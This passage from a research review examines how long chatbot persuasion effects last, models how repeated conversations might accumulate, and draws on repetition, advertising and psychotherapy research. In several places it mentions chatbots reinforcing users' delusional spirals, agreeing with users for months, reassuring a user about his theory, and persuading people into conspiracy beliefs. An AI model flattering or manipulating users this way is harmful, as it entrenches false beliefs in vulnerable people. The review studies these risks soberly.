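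This decline is only an indirect measure of persuasion. The labels count shifts away from the chatbot's position as well as towards it, and participants ended up with nearly the same opinions as people who had only read a statement. Some of the early movement may also come from a change of format, because the first comparison is between a written opinion and a chat message. Participants could also leave once they had spent ten minutes and sent five messages, so those still arguing at turn 20 may have been more stubborn from the start.

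Most of the change in belief during a short conversation probably comes early. The studies that track belief through a conversation suggest this, as does the 200-word message, which had about two thirds of the effect of a full conversation. But an early change doesn't prove that people have reached their limit. The unrestricted AI moved people about 4 points further than the restricted one by putting more content into each turn, so the restricted AI hadn't brought them to their limit. Adding that content in later turns might have had a similar effect, or people might have stopped paying attention.

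### Why longer chats can't simply be compared with shorter ones

The large experiments contain thousands of conversations with different numbers of turns, but participants chose when to stop, and they did so after the chatbot had already begun to persuade them. The chatbot's early effect could therefore have influenced how long they talked, so plotting the effect against conversation length would not give a dose-response curve.

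Suppose a chatbot argues for free buses. Half the people who talk to it find its first reply convincing. Their support for free buses rises by 12 points within two turns, and they stay for all ten turns because they are enjoying the chat. The other half find the reply weak, move by 2 points and leave after two turns. Nothing the chatbot writes after the second turn changes anyone's mind, but on a graph of opinion change against conversation length, the eight extra turns would appear to add 10 points.

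The error can also go in the opposite direction. Someone who agrees by the second turn may stop there, while a determined opponent keeps arguing up to the limit. Long conversations would then look ineffective even if every extra turn helped a little.

Statistical adjustment can't reliably remove this problem. Researchers can compare people who had the same attitude before the conversation, but whether someone stays also depends on how they reacted to the first few replies.

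A fixed length avoids the problem of people leaving at different times. Moore and colleagues used four-turn conversations, and participants who completed the chat gave a rating after every reply, even those that would have made them leave in another experiment. But a rating after the second of four turns may differ from the result of a two-turn conversation. A chatbot with only two replies might use its best argument at once, and a person who expects two more turns may wait before making up their mind.

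A direct test would randomly assign people to a limit of, for example, two, six or ten turns, then compare the groups as assigned, including anyone who left early. No such experiment on AI persuasion appears to have been published, although a small or obscure one may exist.

The closest study is *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024), which looked at people seeking information. Participants put questions to two chatbots in the messaging app Slack. One answered immediately, and the other asked follow-up questions for several turns first. For the second chatbot, the researchers gave GPT-4 an added instruction with the number of turns left before it had to answer. They randomised the order in which each person used the chatbots and chose 40 questions, half of which seemed well suited to a longer conversation and half poorly suited. They measured satisfaction, so their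 results can't show whether longer conversations change beliefs more.

Researchers could easily adapt this method by using a similar counter to end a political conversation after two turns or ten. Deciding what to put in the extra turns is harder. If the ten-turn chatbot offers five times as many facts, a larger effect could come from the facts alone. If it spreads the same facts over more turns, each reply contains less information, and people may get bored. Researchers would need to test both versions to find out whether going back and forth with a chatbot has an effect of its own.

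## How much of the effect lasts, and could repeated conversations add up?

When conversations happen on different days, part of the first one's effect may fade before the next begins. Researchers measure this by surveying participants again weeks or months later. If a conversation puts the treated group 10 points ahead of the control group at first and 4 points ahead a month later, 40% of the effect has persisted. For political opinions, the share that persists tends to be below half after a month, but one experiment on conspiracy beliefs found no fading after two months.

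### Political opinions drift back

In the first of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants after one month. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% of the immediate effect remained for conversations about a set of ten policy issues, and 42% for a much broader set. GPT-4o had moved people by about 10 points, so roughly 4 points were left. These percentages cover only people who answered both surveys, and those who dropped out may have kept more or less of the effect.

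In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues surveyed their American participants again more than a month after the conversation, and 84% of the 2,306 responded. They estimated that 34% of the change in candidate preference remained (95% confidence interval 23% to 44%). When they assumed that everyone who didn't respond had returned fully to their starting opinion, the estimate fell to 25%. The remaining 34% was small in absolute terms, a gap of about 0.8 points on the 100-point scale between people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and those who had talked to the pro-Trump one.

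Lin and colleagues estimated the 34% indirectly, by calculating how well each person's change during the conversation predicted the same person's change a month later. They chose this method because a faded effect is hard to detect. In their simulations, the indirect method detected the remaining effect in 85% of cases, while comparing the groups at follow-up detected it in 41%. But the indirect method also counts people who changed their views for other reasons. Someone who thought hard about the election during the survey, turned against the chatbot's candidate and kept that view would raise the estimate of persistence even though the chatbot had not persuaded them. When the researchers compared the groups directly, about 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, which they could not distinguish from zero.

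The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of the 4,055 did so. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), or about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up. The AI's lead over the humans remained when they adjusted for who came back.

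The effect on donations faded too. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. The researchers could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser (interval −2.2 to 5.0).

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even a small effect after ten months is hard to explain if participants had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. They had also thought that opinions formed during a rapid stream of long messages might fade faster, because people had less time to examine the claims. They found no sign of this, since the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did.

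### A conspiracy belief that stayed lower for two months

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, such as one about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Each person described the theory in their own words, explained what evidence convinced them, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, responding to the evidence that person had given. The control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic.

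The conversation reduced belief in the theory by an average of about 20% of its starting level, so a person who began at 80 would end at about 64. The researchers surveyed participants again after ten days and after two months, and the reduction had not shrunk. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell.

Several differences could explain why this effect lasted while the effect on policy opinions faded. Conspiracy theories depend on claims about what happened, and somebody who learns that a suspicious photograph has an ordinary explanation can't easily go back to finding it suspicious. An opinion about housing policy also depends on values and party loyalty, and people keep hearing arguments from both sides after the experiment ends. The chatbot in the conspiracy experiment also responded to each person's own reasons, although personal information added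 little to persuasion in the policy experiments. The studies used different models, countries and follow-up dates, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. Conspiracy beliefs could also return between the second month and the tenth.

Later experiments have reproduced the immediate effect in new settings. In *Human-AI dialogue research*, Rand, Pennycook and Costello list several of their team's papers, including one in which the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought the AI was human. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports a similar experiment with 1,224 adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. Short conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced their belief in these theories.

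The conspiracy experiment may be a better guide to crisis cases than the policy experiments, because a delusion about faster-than-light travel is also a belief about facts. But the chatbot in that experiment weakened a false belief, while a delusional spiral strengthens one. Hackenburg and colleagues cite newer work by Costello's team in which chatbots persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. If those beliefs last as long as the corrections did, they would fade very little between one day's conversation and the next.

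### Moral judgements, kidney markets and confidence

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their rating and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Forty-seven people returned after 14 to 16 days.

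The changes were still there two weeks later. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger because a standardised measure of its size was larger at follow-up, but their average ratings give little support to this. In the leniency condition, ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. But ratings of the control acts also fell over those two weeks, from 5.58 to 5.38. After subtracting the changes in the control ratings, the effect is 0.47 points at both times. The differences between the immediate and later ratings weren't statistically significant either.

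Ratings could also have shifted without any persuasion. Very high and very low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer a second time, and the chatbot argued in that same direction. This drift would go mostly unnoticed in the control acts, because they included both high and low ratings and the shifts would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. The lasting effects were also quite narrow, as the chatbot's slight overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers had disappeared two weeks later.

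Sheen (2025), in the master's thesis *Durable attitude change using active processing*, followed people for eighteen weeks after a conversation about free trade or legal markets for kidneys with GPT-3.5, an older model. The chatbot argued from consequences, argued from moral duties, appealed to emotion or told a story. Most of the changes in attitude remained after one week. After seven weeks only the story still had a detectable effect, yet at eighteen weeks Sheen could detect a change across all the participants combined. Both results can be true because an effect too small to detect in one group may be detectable when the groups are pooled.

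Sheen also found that people who vividly remembered talking to the AI had changed their attitudes more, whereas how accurately they remembered the argument was unrelated to attitude change. This is only a correlation, and a conversation may be more memorable because it changed someone's mind. But the finding suggests that an effect can outlast memory of the arguments that produced it.

In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik randomly assigned GPT-4 to challenge people's political views, reinforce them or discuss them neutrally. The 1,293 participants had a three-round conversation and answered again 10 to 21 days later. Challenges lowered people's confidence in their beliefs by about 4 points, and this lasted. Reinforcement raised confidence less reliably. The experiment may understate the effect of chatbots that agree with their users, because people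 who are already confident have little room to move up on a scale, and three rounds of agreement is very little compared with the months of it in the chat logs.

The table compares the follow-ups. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | Outcome | Time to follow-up | Took part again | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | moral judgement | 14–16 days | 47 of 53 | no significant fading |
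| Sevi and Mekik | confidence in political beliefs | 10–21 days | 1,293 in both waves | reduction of about 4 points persisted |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 experiments | policy opinion | 1 month | – | 36% and 42% of the effect |
| Lin and colleagues | candidate preference | over 1 month | 84% of 2,306 | 34% (23% to 44%) |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | conspiracy belief | 2 months | – | no fading |
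| Sheen | opinion on kidney markets or free trade | 18 weeks | – | a detectable overall change |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | policy opinion, after talking to AI | 5–10 months | 2,782 of 4,055 | 1.9 of 12.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | charity donation | 4.5 months | – | no detectable effect |

### A simple model of build-up

Suppose that every conversation adds *e* points to a person's opinion, and that a share *r* of the total survives until the next conversation. After the first conversation the total is *e*. By the time of the second, *er* is left, and the second conversation brings the total to *e* + *er*. The third brings it to *e* + *er* + *er*², and so on. After *n* conversations the sum is:

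total = *e* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *r* is below 1, then *r*ⁿ shrinks towards zero as the conversations continue, and the total levels off at *e* ÷ (1 − *r*). At that point, each new conversation only replaces what has faded since the last one.

As a rough illustration using values suggested by the 2025 experiments, suppose one conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the effect remains a month later. Someone who has one conversation a month would reach 10 points after the first, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third. The total could never go above 10 ÷ 0.6, or about 17 points, so years of monthly conversations would have less than twice the effect of a single one.

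The limit is much higher if the conversations happen every day. To calculate it, we need to know how much of the effect survives a single day. The simplest assumption is exponential fading, in which the same proportion of the remaining effect disappears each day. If 40% survives 30 days, then about 97% survives one day, because 0.97 to the power of 30 is about 0.4. The limit is then about 33 times *e*, or 332 points.

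No one can move 332 points on a 100-point scale, so at least one assumption must be wrong. The most doubtful assumption is that the thirtieth conversation moves a person as much as the first.

### What if later conversations add less?

Imagine instead that a person can move at most *M* points, and that each conversation closes a share *k* of the distance still left. If *x* is the total after one conversation, then *rx* is left when the next begins, and the remaining distance is *M* − *rx*. The next conversation closes a share *k* of that distance, so the new total is:

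*rx* + *k*(*M* − *rx*)

The total stops growing when it is the same after each conversation as after the one before. Setting the expression equal to *x* and solving gives the limit:

limit = *kM* ÷ (1 − *r*(1 − *k*))

If *M* is 50, for a person who starts in the middle of the scale, and *k* is 0.2, the first conversation still adds 10 points (20% of 50). The total now levels off at about 15 points with monthly conversations, close to the earlier result, and at about 45 points with daily conversations, which leaves the person almost completely convinced.

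Conversations could also add much less than this. Perhaps the chatbot has one set of good arguments, and hearing them again only reminds the person of what they had forgotten. Each conversation would then bring the total back to 10 points but no higher. This is the same formula with *M* = 10 and *k* = 1.

| Time between conversations | Share that survives | Each adds 10 points | Each closes 20% of the distance to 50 | Each only restores what faded |
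|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.40 | 17 | 15 | 10 |
| 7 days | 0.81 | 52 | 28 | 10 |
| 1 day | 0.97 | 332 | 45 | 10 |

The last three columns show where the total settles, in points. In all three versions, the first conversation adds 10 points, and 4 of them remain a month later. Yet the total from daily conversations could settle at 10 points, 45 points or an impossible 332. To predict the effect of many conversations, we therefore need to know how much the later ones add, as well as how long one conversation's effect lasts.

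These calculations also show which experiments would help. If people had a second conversation after a month, the totals would be 14, 13.2 and 10 points, and only an extremely large experiment could tell 14 from 13.2. After ten daily conversations, the totals would be about 87, 41 and 10, which even a fairly small experiment could distinguish. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations "sustain or compound" the effects they found.

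### What the models leave out

The models are only illustrations, and exponential fading looks doubtful given existing data. If 60% of an effect disappeared every month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14% left after a median of ten months, and even the bottom of their confidence interval, 0.4 points out of 12.9, is about 3%. The one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments, with different AI models and issues, but these differences probably don't explain so large a gap. More likely, much of the effect fades within weeks and the rest fades very slowly.

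If part of the effect fades slowly, it can accumulate even when conversations are far apart. Suppose that 1.4 of the 10 points never fade and the other 8.6 fade quickly enough to leave 4 points in total after a month. With one such conversation a month, the total after a year would be about 29 points, compared with 17 in the simplest model. It would keep rising until it reached the end of the scale, because each conversation adds another 1.4 lasting points. This again assumes that later conversations add as much as earlier ones. If they repeat the same arguments, the lasting part may not grow at all.

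Averages can hide differences between people here too. If 40% of an effect remains after a month, four people in ten may have kept all of it while the other six lost everything. In the version where each conversation closes 20% of the distance to 50, the four who keep the whole effect would reach about 47 points after twelve monthly conversations. The other six would reach 10 points after each conversation and fall back to zero before the next. We can't tell whether such a minority exists from a follow-up that reports only the average.

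Real conversations aren't identical either. A later conversation could move an irritated person away from the chatbot's position, while someone who has come to trust the chatbot may be influenced more by the twentieth conversation than by the first. A chatbot with stored memory can also resume an argument where it left off, which none of the formulas account for.

The share that survives also depends on what happens between conversations. Participants in an experiment go back to their families, jobs and newspapers, and some of the effect presumably fades because other people disagree with what the chatbot told them. Ben has some of this outside contact, because he talks to his sister between his sessions about the neighbours. A person who spends fourteen hours a day with a chatbot has much less, and starts the next conversation within a few hours. For that person, *r* could be close to 1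 even on subjects where most of the effect on the average participant fades within a month.

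## What does research on repeated messages and repeated human conversations show?

Psychologists have tested for decades how a message's effect changes with repetition, using material simpler than conversations, such as trivia statements, recorded arguments and advertisements. In most of their experiments, the first few exposures produce most of the effect. With more exposure, the effect levels off or reverses, depending on the material. Psychotherapy is more like months of chatbot conversations, and research on it also finds that most improvement comes early. But patients often decide when to stop, which makes it hard to tell how much each additional session helps.

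### Repeated claims seem truer

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Most experiments on it show a statement no more than three times. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated some statements up to 27 times. Over about an hour, they showed people obscure facts in random order, such as how long a giraffe is pregnant, for four seconds at a time, and asked how interesting each one was. A week later, participants rated the same facts and some new ones from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

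| Times seen a week earlier | Average rating, first experiment (51 people) | Average rating, second experiment (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, seeing a fact once raised its rating by 0.62 points. The next eight viewings added 0.52 points, or 0.065 each. The last eighteen added 0.09, or 0.005 each, and the differences between 9, 18 and 27 viewings were not statistically significant.

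Hassan and Barber describe this curve as logarithmic, with the same gain from every doubling. Such a curve has no ceiling, so belief could in theory keep rising indefinitely, by smaller and smaller amounts. But they compared it only with a straight line, and their averages flatten faster than a logarithm would. They added one to each count because zero has no logarithm, so going from no viewings to one counts as a doubling (from 1 to 2). That doubling added 0.62 points, compared with about 0.22 points per doubling between one and nine viewings and about 0.06 between nine and 27. It would be unwise to extend the curve to the thousands of messages in a chat log.

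Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for an apparent lack of small studies with weak results, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which is fairly small. They did not analyse the number of repetitions, so the evidence on high numbers of repetitions still comes from a few small experiments.

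In the same analysis, the effect of repetition on perceived truth was 0.63 when statements were reworded with the same meaning, compared with 0.36 when they were repeated exactly. The difference was not significant, and only 16 of the 366 estimates involved rewording, but there is no sign that rewording weakens the effect. A chatbot that rephrases a claim every day would probably still make it seem truer.

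The effect of repetition also depends on what people do when they first encounter a claim. It was 0.10 when they judged whether the claim was true, compared with 0.42 when they did something unrelated, such as rating how interesting it was. When researchers signalled at the first exposure that a claim was false, people later rated it as slightly less true than a new one.

This may not protect a user who keeps asking whether their theory is right, as Allan Brooks's lawyers say he did. He was asking the source of the claims, so each reassurance was closer to a label marking the claim as true. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the effect was 0.70 for statements with such a label and 0.43 for statements with no label. That difference disappeared in one of their checks, so a "true" label may add nothing, but it doesn't work as a warning.

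Having good reason to reject a claim offers only limited protection against the effect of repetition. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that repeating such claims increased belief in them even among people who endorse climate science.

### Liking rises, then falls

Repetition also changes how much people like something. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that people come to like a neutral, unfamiliar thing more just by encountering it more often. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, his evidence for this "mere exposure" effect included findings that people tend to rate common words more favourably and enjoy familiar music more.

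A later meta-analysis, published in 2017 and covering 268 exposure curves, found that liking rises with repetition and then falls. Hassan and Barber cite it as putting the peak at about 62 exposures, but other summaries put it much earlier. *Headlines win elections*, an experiment with fictitious news about politicians, notes that about 10 presentations usually produce a reliable effect, and that liking for some kinds of material falls after 30 or more. The experiment used 40 presentations as a hard test because earlier evidence suggested that the effect was weakest there. These summaries disagree about whether liking is still rising at 40 exposures, so we can't use them to predict when someone will tire of a chatbot.

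A common explanation for the rise and fall involves two processes. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes them as growing comfort with something that turns out to be harmless, followed by boredom. Learning about a new thing is also rewarding in itself. People learn simple things faster, so they get bored of them sooner. A conversation offers far more to learn than a picture, so if this explanation is right, boredom should set in later.

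### Repeated arguments and advertisements

People can disagree with an argument, and their agreement with it can start to fall after only a few repeats. Cacioppo and Petty (1979), in *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion*, played people a recorded message up to five times in a row. In both experiments, agreement first rose and then fell.

*What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?* briefly summarizes the second experiment, which shows more about why. The 193 students listened through headphones to a well-argued case for spending more on their university. Some heard that this would not raise tuition fees, and others that fees would go up by $70 a quarter. The students heard the message one, three or five times, rated their agreement on a 15-point scale, and then had three minutes to list the thoughts they had while listening.

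Students' agreement with the message rose at first, peaked after three hearings, and then fell. The number of counterarguments they listed fell at first and then rose, while thoughts unrelated to the topic increased with every repeat. The number of the message's arguments that students could recall was almost unrelated to how much they agreed with it.

Cacioppo and Petty explain the curve by how listeners respond to repetition. At first, hearing the message again gives them time to recognize the strength of a good argument. Later they get bored or feel pressured, and start looking for faults. Psychologists call this resistance to pressure "reactance".

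Reactance can also begin while repetition is still making a claim more believable. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who gave people a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. More repetition made the claim seem truer, but also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their belief. Koch and Zerback used a statistical model to separate these two effects, so the evidence for each is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect of repetition.

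Advertisements lose their effect more slowly with repetition. Schmidt and Eisend (2015), in *Advertising Repetition*, combined earlier experiments and found that attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures. Recall rose in a straight line until at least the eighth exposure. People can therefore keep learning a message after it has stopped improving their attitudes.

The effect of repetition also depends on how much people care about the topic. In *The Effects of Personal Relevance and Repetition on Persuasive Processing*, Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004) played students a recording that made either a strong or a weak case for compulsory final exams. Students heard it once or three times. Some thought that their own university was considering the change, while others thought that high school pupils had made the recording for a psychology experiment. Repetition widened the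 gap in persuasiveness between the strong and weak versions among students with a stake in the issue and narrowed it among the others. The wider gap is a sign that students with a stake were examining the arguments more closely.

Repetition can help people notice weak arguments, but only if they have both the motivation and the ability to judge them. A student can easily judge an argument for exams. Someone who believes they have discovered a new law of physics cares a great deal about the topic, but without training in physics they may find the fiftieth page of equations as convincing as the first.

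### Does variety prevent boredom?

If boredom limits the effect of repetition, an advertiser might avoid that limit by varying the advertisement. *Predicting the Effectiveness of Different Strategies of Advertising Variation* (Schumann, Petty and Clemons, 1990) describes a 1969 test in which viewers had to keep pressing a foot pedal for the picture to stay clear. After six showings of the same commercial, viewers' interest was falling quickly, but it held up when they saw six different commercials for the same product.

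Schumann and colleagues ran two experiments with advertisements for an invented pen. In the first, the varied advertisements made the same points with different layouts and endorsers. Some students expected to choose a free pen at the end, and others a free mouthwash. The mouthwash group had little reason to think about pens. In that group, students who saw four different advertisements liked the pen about as much as those who saw only one, while students who saw the same advertisement four times liked it less. At eight exposures, variety no longer made a difference in this group.

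The second experiment kept the advertisements' appearance the same but gave two new reasons to buy the pen in each one. This time, the students who expected to choose a pen rated the pen and the campaign more favourably after three varied advertisements than after three identical ones, although the difference for the pen was only marginally significant. At five exposures, the advantage of variety had again disappeared.

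New arguments therefore seem to delay boredom without preventing it, at least for pens. Each group in the second experiment had only 20 students, so the researchers could have missed a smaller advantage remaining at five exposures. The amount people can learn about a pen is also limited. Schumann and colleagues had ten arguments, whereas a chatbot can keep producing new ones for months.

The time between exposures also matters. Janiszewski, Noel and Sawyer (2003) reviewed 97 experiments on verbal learning and concluded that the effects of repeated advertising depend on how far apart the exposures are. Hassan and Barber expect the illusory truth effect to be stronger when repeats are spread out, and early results from their laboratory support this. If that holds for conversations, Ben's theory about his neighbours could seem truer than Ana's after 200 messages each, because Ben spread his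 over a month.

### A month of the other side's news

In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) tested the effects of much more exposure outside the laboratory. In September 2020 they paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American television channel, to watch its more liberal rival CNN.

According to CJR (2022), the experiment involved about 800 people who reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week. Nine in ten identified as Republicans. Broockman and Kalla assigned more than 300 of them to watch CNN for $15 an hour and quizzed them regularly to check that they were paying attention. This group watched nearly six hours of CNN a week on average, or about 25 hours over the month. That is more than 160 times as long as a nine-minute conversation with a chatbot.

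The effects were clear but modest. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, people who had watched CNN were 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, 7 points more likely to support voting by mail, and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. They did not change which party they identified with. These figures appear to be differences in how many people held each view, so we can't compare them directly with shifts on a 0–100 attitude scale.

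After the payments stopped, most of the viewers went back to Fox. Two months later, many of the effects seemed to have faded, although Kalla described the later data as inconclusive.

Even a month of steady exposure didn't overturn these viewers' politics. But 25 hours of CNN is far less than the roughly 700 hours of Fox they would watch in a year. Broockman and Kalla also didn't tell them to stop watching Fox during the experiment, as Truth or Fiction notes, so some may have kept hearing the opposite view every day.

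Viewers also had to be paid to watch CNN. Broockman said at an event covered by PolitiFact that "partisan media exercises real power" because its audience doesn't want to watch the alternatives. A person who spends months with a chatbot has chosen it and returns to it unprompted, so the chatbot is more like Fox in this experiment than CNN. The fading of CNN's influence is therefore weak evidence of what happens when the habit continues.

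Broockman and Kalla offered everyone in the CNN group the same month of viewing, so the experiment also can't show how the effect changes with exposure, such as whether the fourth week added anything to the first. CNN wasn't repeating a fixed message either. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla discuss "partisan coverage filtering", in which channels leave out news that doesn't suit their side. Some of the effect may have come from facts that the viewers had never heard before.

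### How many sessions of psychotherapy does it take?

Psychotherapy is closer to chatbot use than any of these, because its two-way conversations continue for weeks or months. In 1986 Howard and colleagues proposed treating one session as a unit of dose. They used data on outpatients to estimate how many sessions it takes for a given share of patients to improve. *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?* gives their best-known results. About 50% of patients had measurably improved by eight sessions, and about 75% by 26.

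Howard and colleagues fitted a probit curve, as *Reviewing methodological approaches to dose-response modelling in complex interventions* explains. It assumes that each patient needs some number of sessions to improve and that the logarithms of these numbers follow a bell curve. A curve of this kind that passes through their two results is:

share improved = Φ(0.57 × ln(*d* ÷ 8))

Here *d* is the number of sessions, ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ converts a position on the bell curve into the share of patients below it. The formula gives 12% after one session, 50% after eight, 75% after 26 and 86% after 52. So the second half-year of weekly therapy would help only about one patient in nine reach the threshold.

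Some of this levelling off comes from the way Howard and colleagues measured success. A patient who has improved counts once, however much better they get afterwards, and the share of patients who have improved can't go above 100%. The curve could therefore flatten even if every patient kept improving at the same speed.

Hansen, Lambert and Forman also doubted the numbers, arguing that the data didn't reflect ordinary practice. They found that only 20% of patients in ordinary practice improved, after an average of five sessions, while the formula above would predict 39%. They concluded that more than half of patients would make a clinically significant gain only if treatment could run well past 20 sessions.

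### Stopping when it is good enough

A more basic problem is that patients in ordinary practice don't stop therapy at random. According to the "good-enough level" model, they stay until they feel well enough and then leave, so patients who improve quickly have fewer sessions than those who improve slowly.

Take three imaginary patients who each want their score on a depression questionnaire to fall by 10 points.

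| Patient | Improvement per session | Sessions before stopping | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 5 points | 2 | 10 points |
| Dev | 2 points | 5 | 10 points |
| Elin | 0.5 points | 20 | 10 points |

None of the three patients has diminishing returns. Elin's twentieth session, for example, helps her exactly as much as her first. Yet a graph of each patient's total improvement against their number of sessions would be flat, as if Elin's 18 extra sessions had done nothing. A graph of the share of patients who have reached their goal would rise from one third after two sessions to two thirds after five and 100% after twenty, which looks like the levelling curve that Howard and colleagues found. Neither graph shows how any one patient improves from session to session.

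Data from real clinics fall between these pictures. *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* compares improvement on a depression questionnaire among patients who attended two to 20 sessions. Patients who attended more sessions had improved more, by about a point per session up to seven sessions, after which the improvement levelled off.

The good-enough level model can explain the flat part. The initial rise is probably related to patients dropping out, since 87% of dropouts left before the eighth session. Dropouts attended a median of four sessions, compared with eight for patients who finished. People who attend only a few sessions are therefore a mix of quick successes and early failures, and a single average can't describe both groups.

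One way around this is to compare whole trials, in which researchers planned the number of sessions. *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression* summarises such a meta-analysis. The number of sessions was only weakly associated with the benefit, and the association was no longer significant after adjustment for other differences between the trials. The frequency of sessions mattered more. With the same total number of sessions, having two a week instead of one was associated with an effect 0.45 standard deviations larger, and a later randomised trial confirmed that frequency makes a difference.

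However, *Dose-response relationship in digital psychological therapies for people with psychosis* found that the number, length and frequency of sessions did not predict how well the treatments worked. These treatments were delivered by computer or phone to people who may have delusions. The analysis compared at most 26 results, from trials that differed in many other ways, so it could easily have missed an effect of dose.

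The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a guideline for treating depression, recommends 12 to 16 therapy sessions for most patients. It notes that most improvement comes in the early sessions, but describes the relationship between the number of sessions attended and improvement as unclear.

### Do these curves apply to chatbots?

Many repetitions in a laboratory can still add up to a very short exposure. The table gives rough totals, assuming 50-minute therapy sessions.

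| Research | What people were exposed to | Amount | Total time | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassan and Barber | one trivia fact | 27 viewings | under 2 minutes | levels off |
| Cacioppo and Petty | one recorded argument | 5 hearings | – | rises, then falls |
| Schumann and colleagues | advertisements for a pen | 8 viewings | about 3 minutes | advantage of variety disappears |
| Broockman and Kalla | television news | 1 month | about 25 hours | not tested |
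| Howard and colleagues | psychotherapy | 26 sessions | about 22 hours | levels off |

The median chat log contains roughly 130 hours of conversation, five or six times the hours spent in the month of watching CNN or the half-year of therapy, so these curves are guesses beyond about 25 hours.

A chatbot can also respond to objections immediately. Cacioppo and Petty replayed the same recording, so a student who thought of an objection during the fourth hearing got no answer during the fifth. If agreement fell because counterarguments accumulated, a chatbot that keeps answering them might delay the fall for a long time or prevent it. However, none of these experiments tested a persuader who answers back, and a person who feels pressured may resent a good answer as much as a repeated message.

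Most participants in these studies also didn't ask for the message. They sat in a laboratory for course credit or were paid to watch CNN, and they couldn't easily leave when they got bored. But someone who tires of a chatbot after thirty conversations will probably stop using it, so the people who reach three hundred are mainly those who didn't tire of it. Even if most users get bored, there may be little sign of it among heavy users.

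Reactance depends on people noticing that someone wants to change their mind. They are likely to notice when a chatbot argues against their politics day after day, so the rising and falling curve may be a reasonable guide to that kind of persuasion. In a delusional spiral, the chatbot often agrees with something the user suggested first, so the user has little reason to feel pushed. The closer comparison there is with repeated claims, which seem truer with each repeat until the effect levels off.

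But the harm from a belief could keep growing after the belief itself has levelled off. A person can become completely certain in the first week and spend the next two months acting on that belief, losing sleep and falling out with their family. Hassan and Barber measured only how true a statement seemed, so their results don't cover these consequences.

The good-enough level model matters for chatbots because people also use them for comfort. A lonely person who feels better after five evenings of chatting may stop there, while another who gets only a little relief each time may return for months. The second person's log would be much longer even though each conversation helped less, so researchers can't judge how strongly a chatbot affected its user from the length of the log alone. Therapy tends to have an agreed end and a therapist who can notice that it isn't working, but a person returning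 to a chatbot usually has to make that judgement on their own.

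## What happens when people talk to a chatbot repeatedly for weeks?

In five experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers randomly assigned people to different chatbots and had them return for more conversations over three weeks to two months. The conversations changed people's relationship with the chatbot more clearly than their opinions or wellbeing. But none of the experiments randomly varied the number of sessions, so they can't directly show whether twenty conversations do more than five.

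### Do opinions keep moving?

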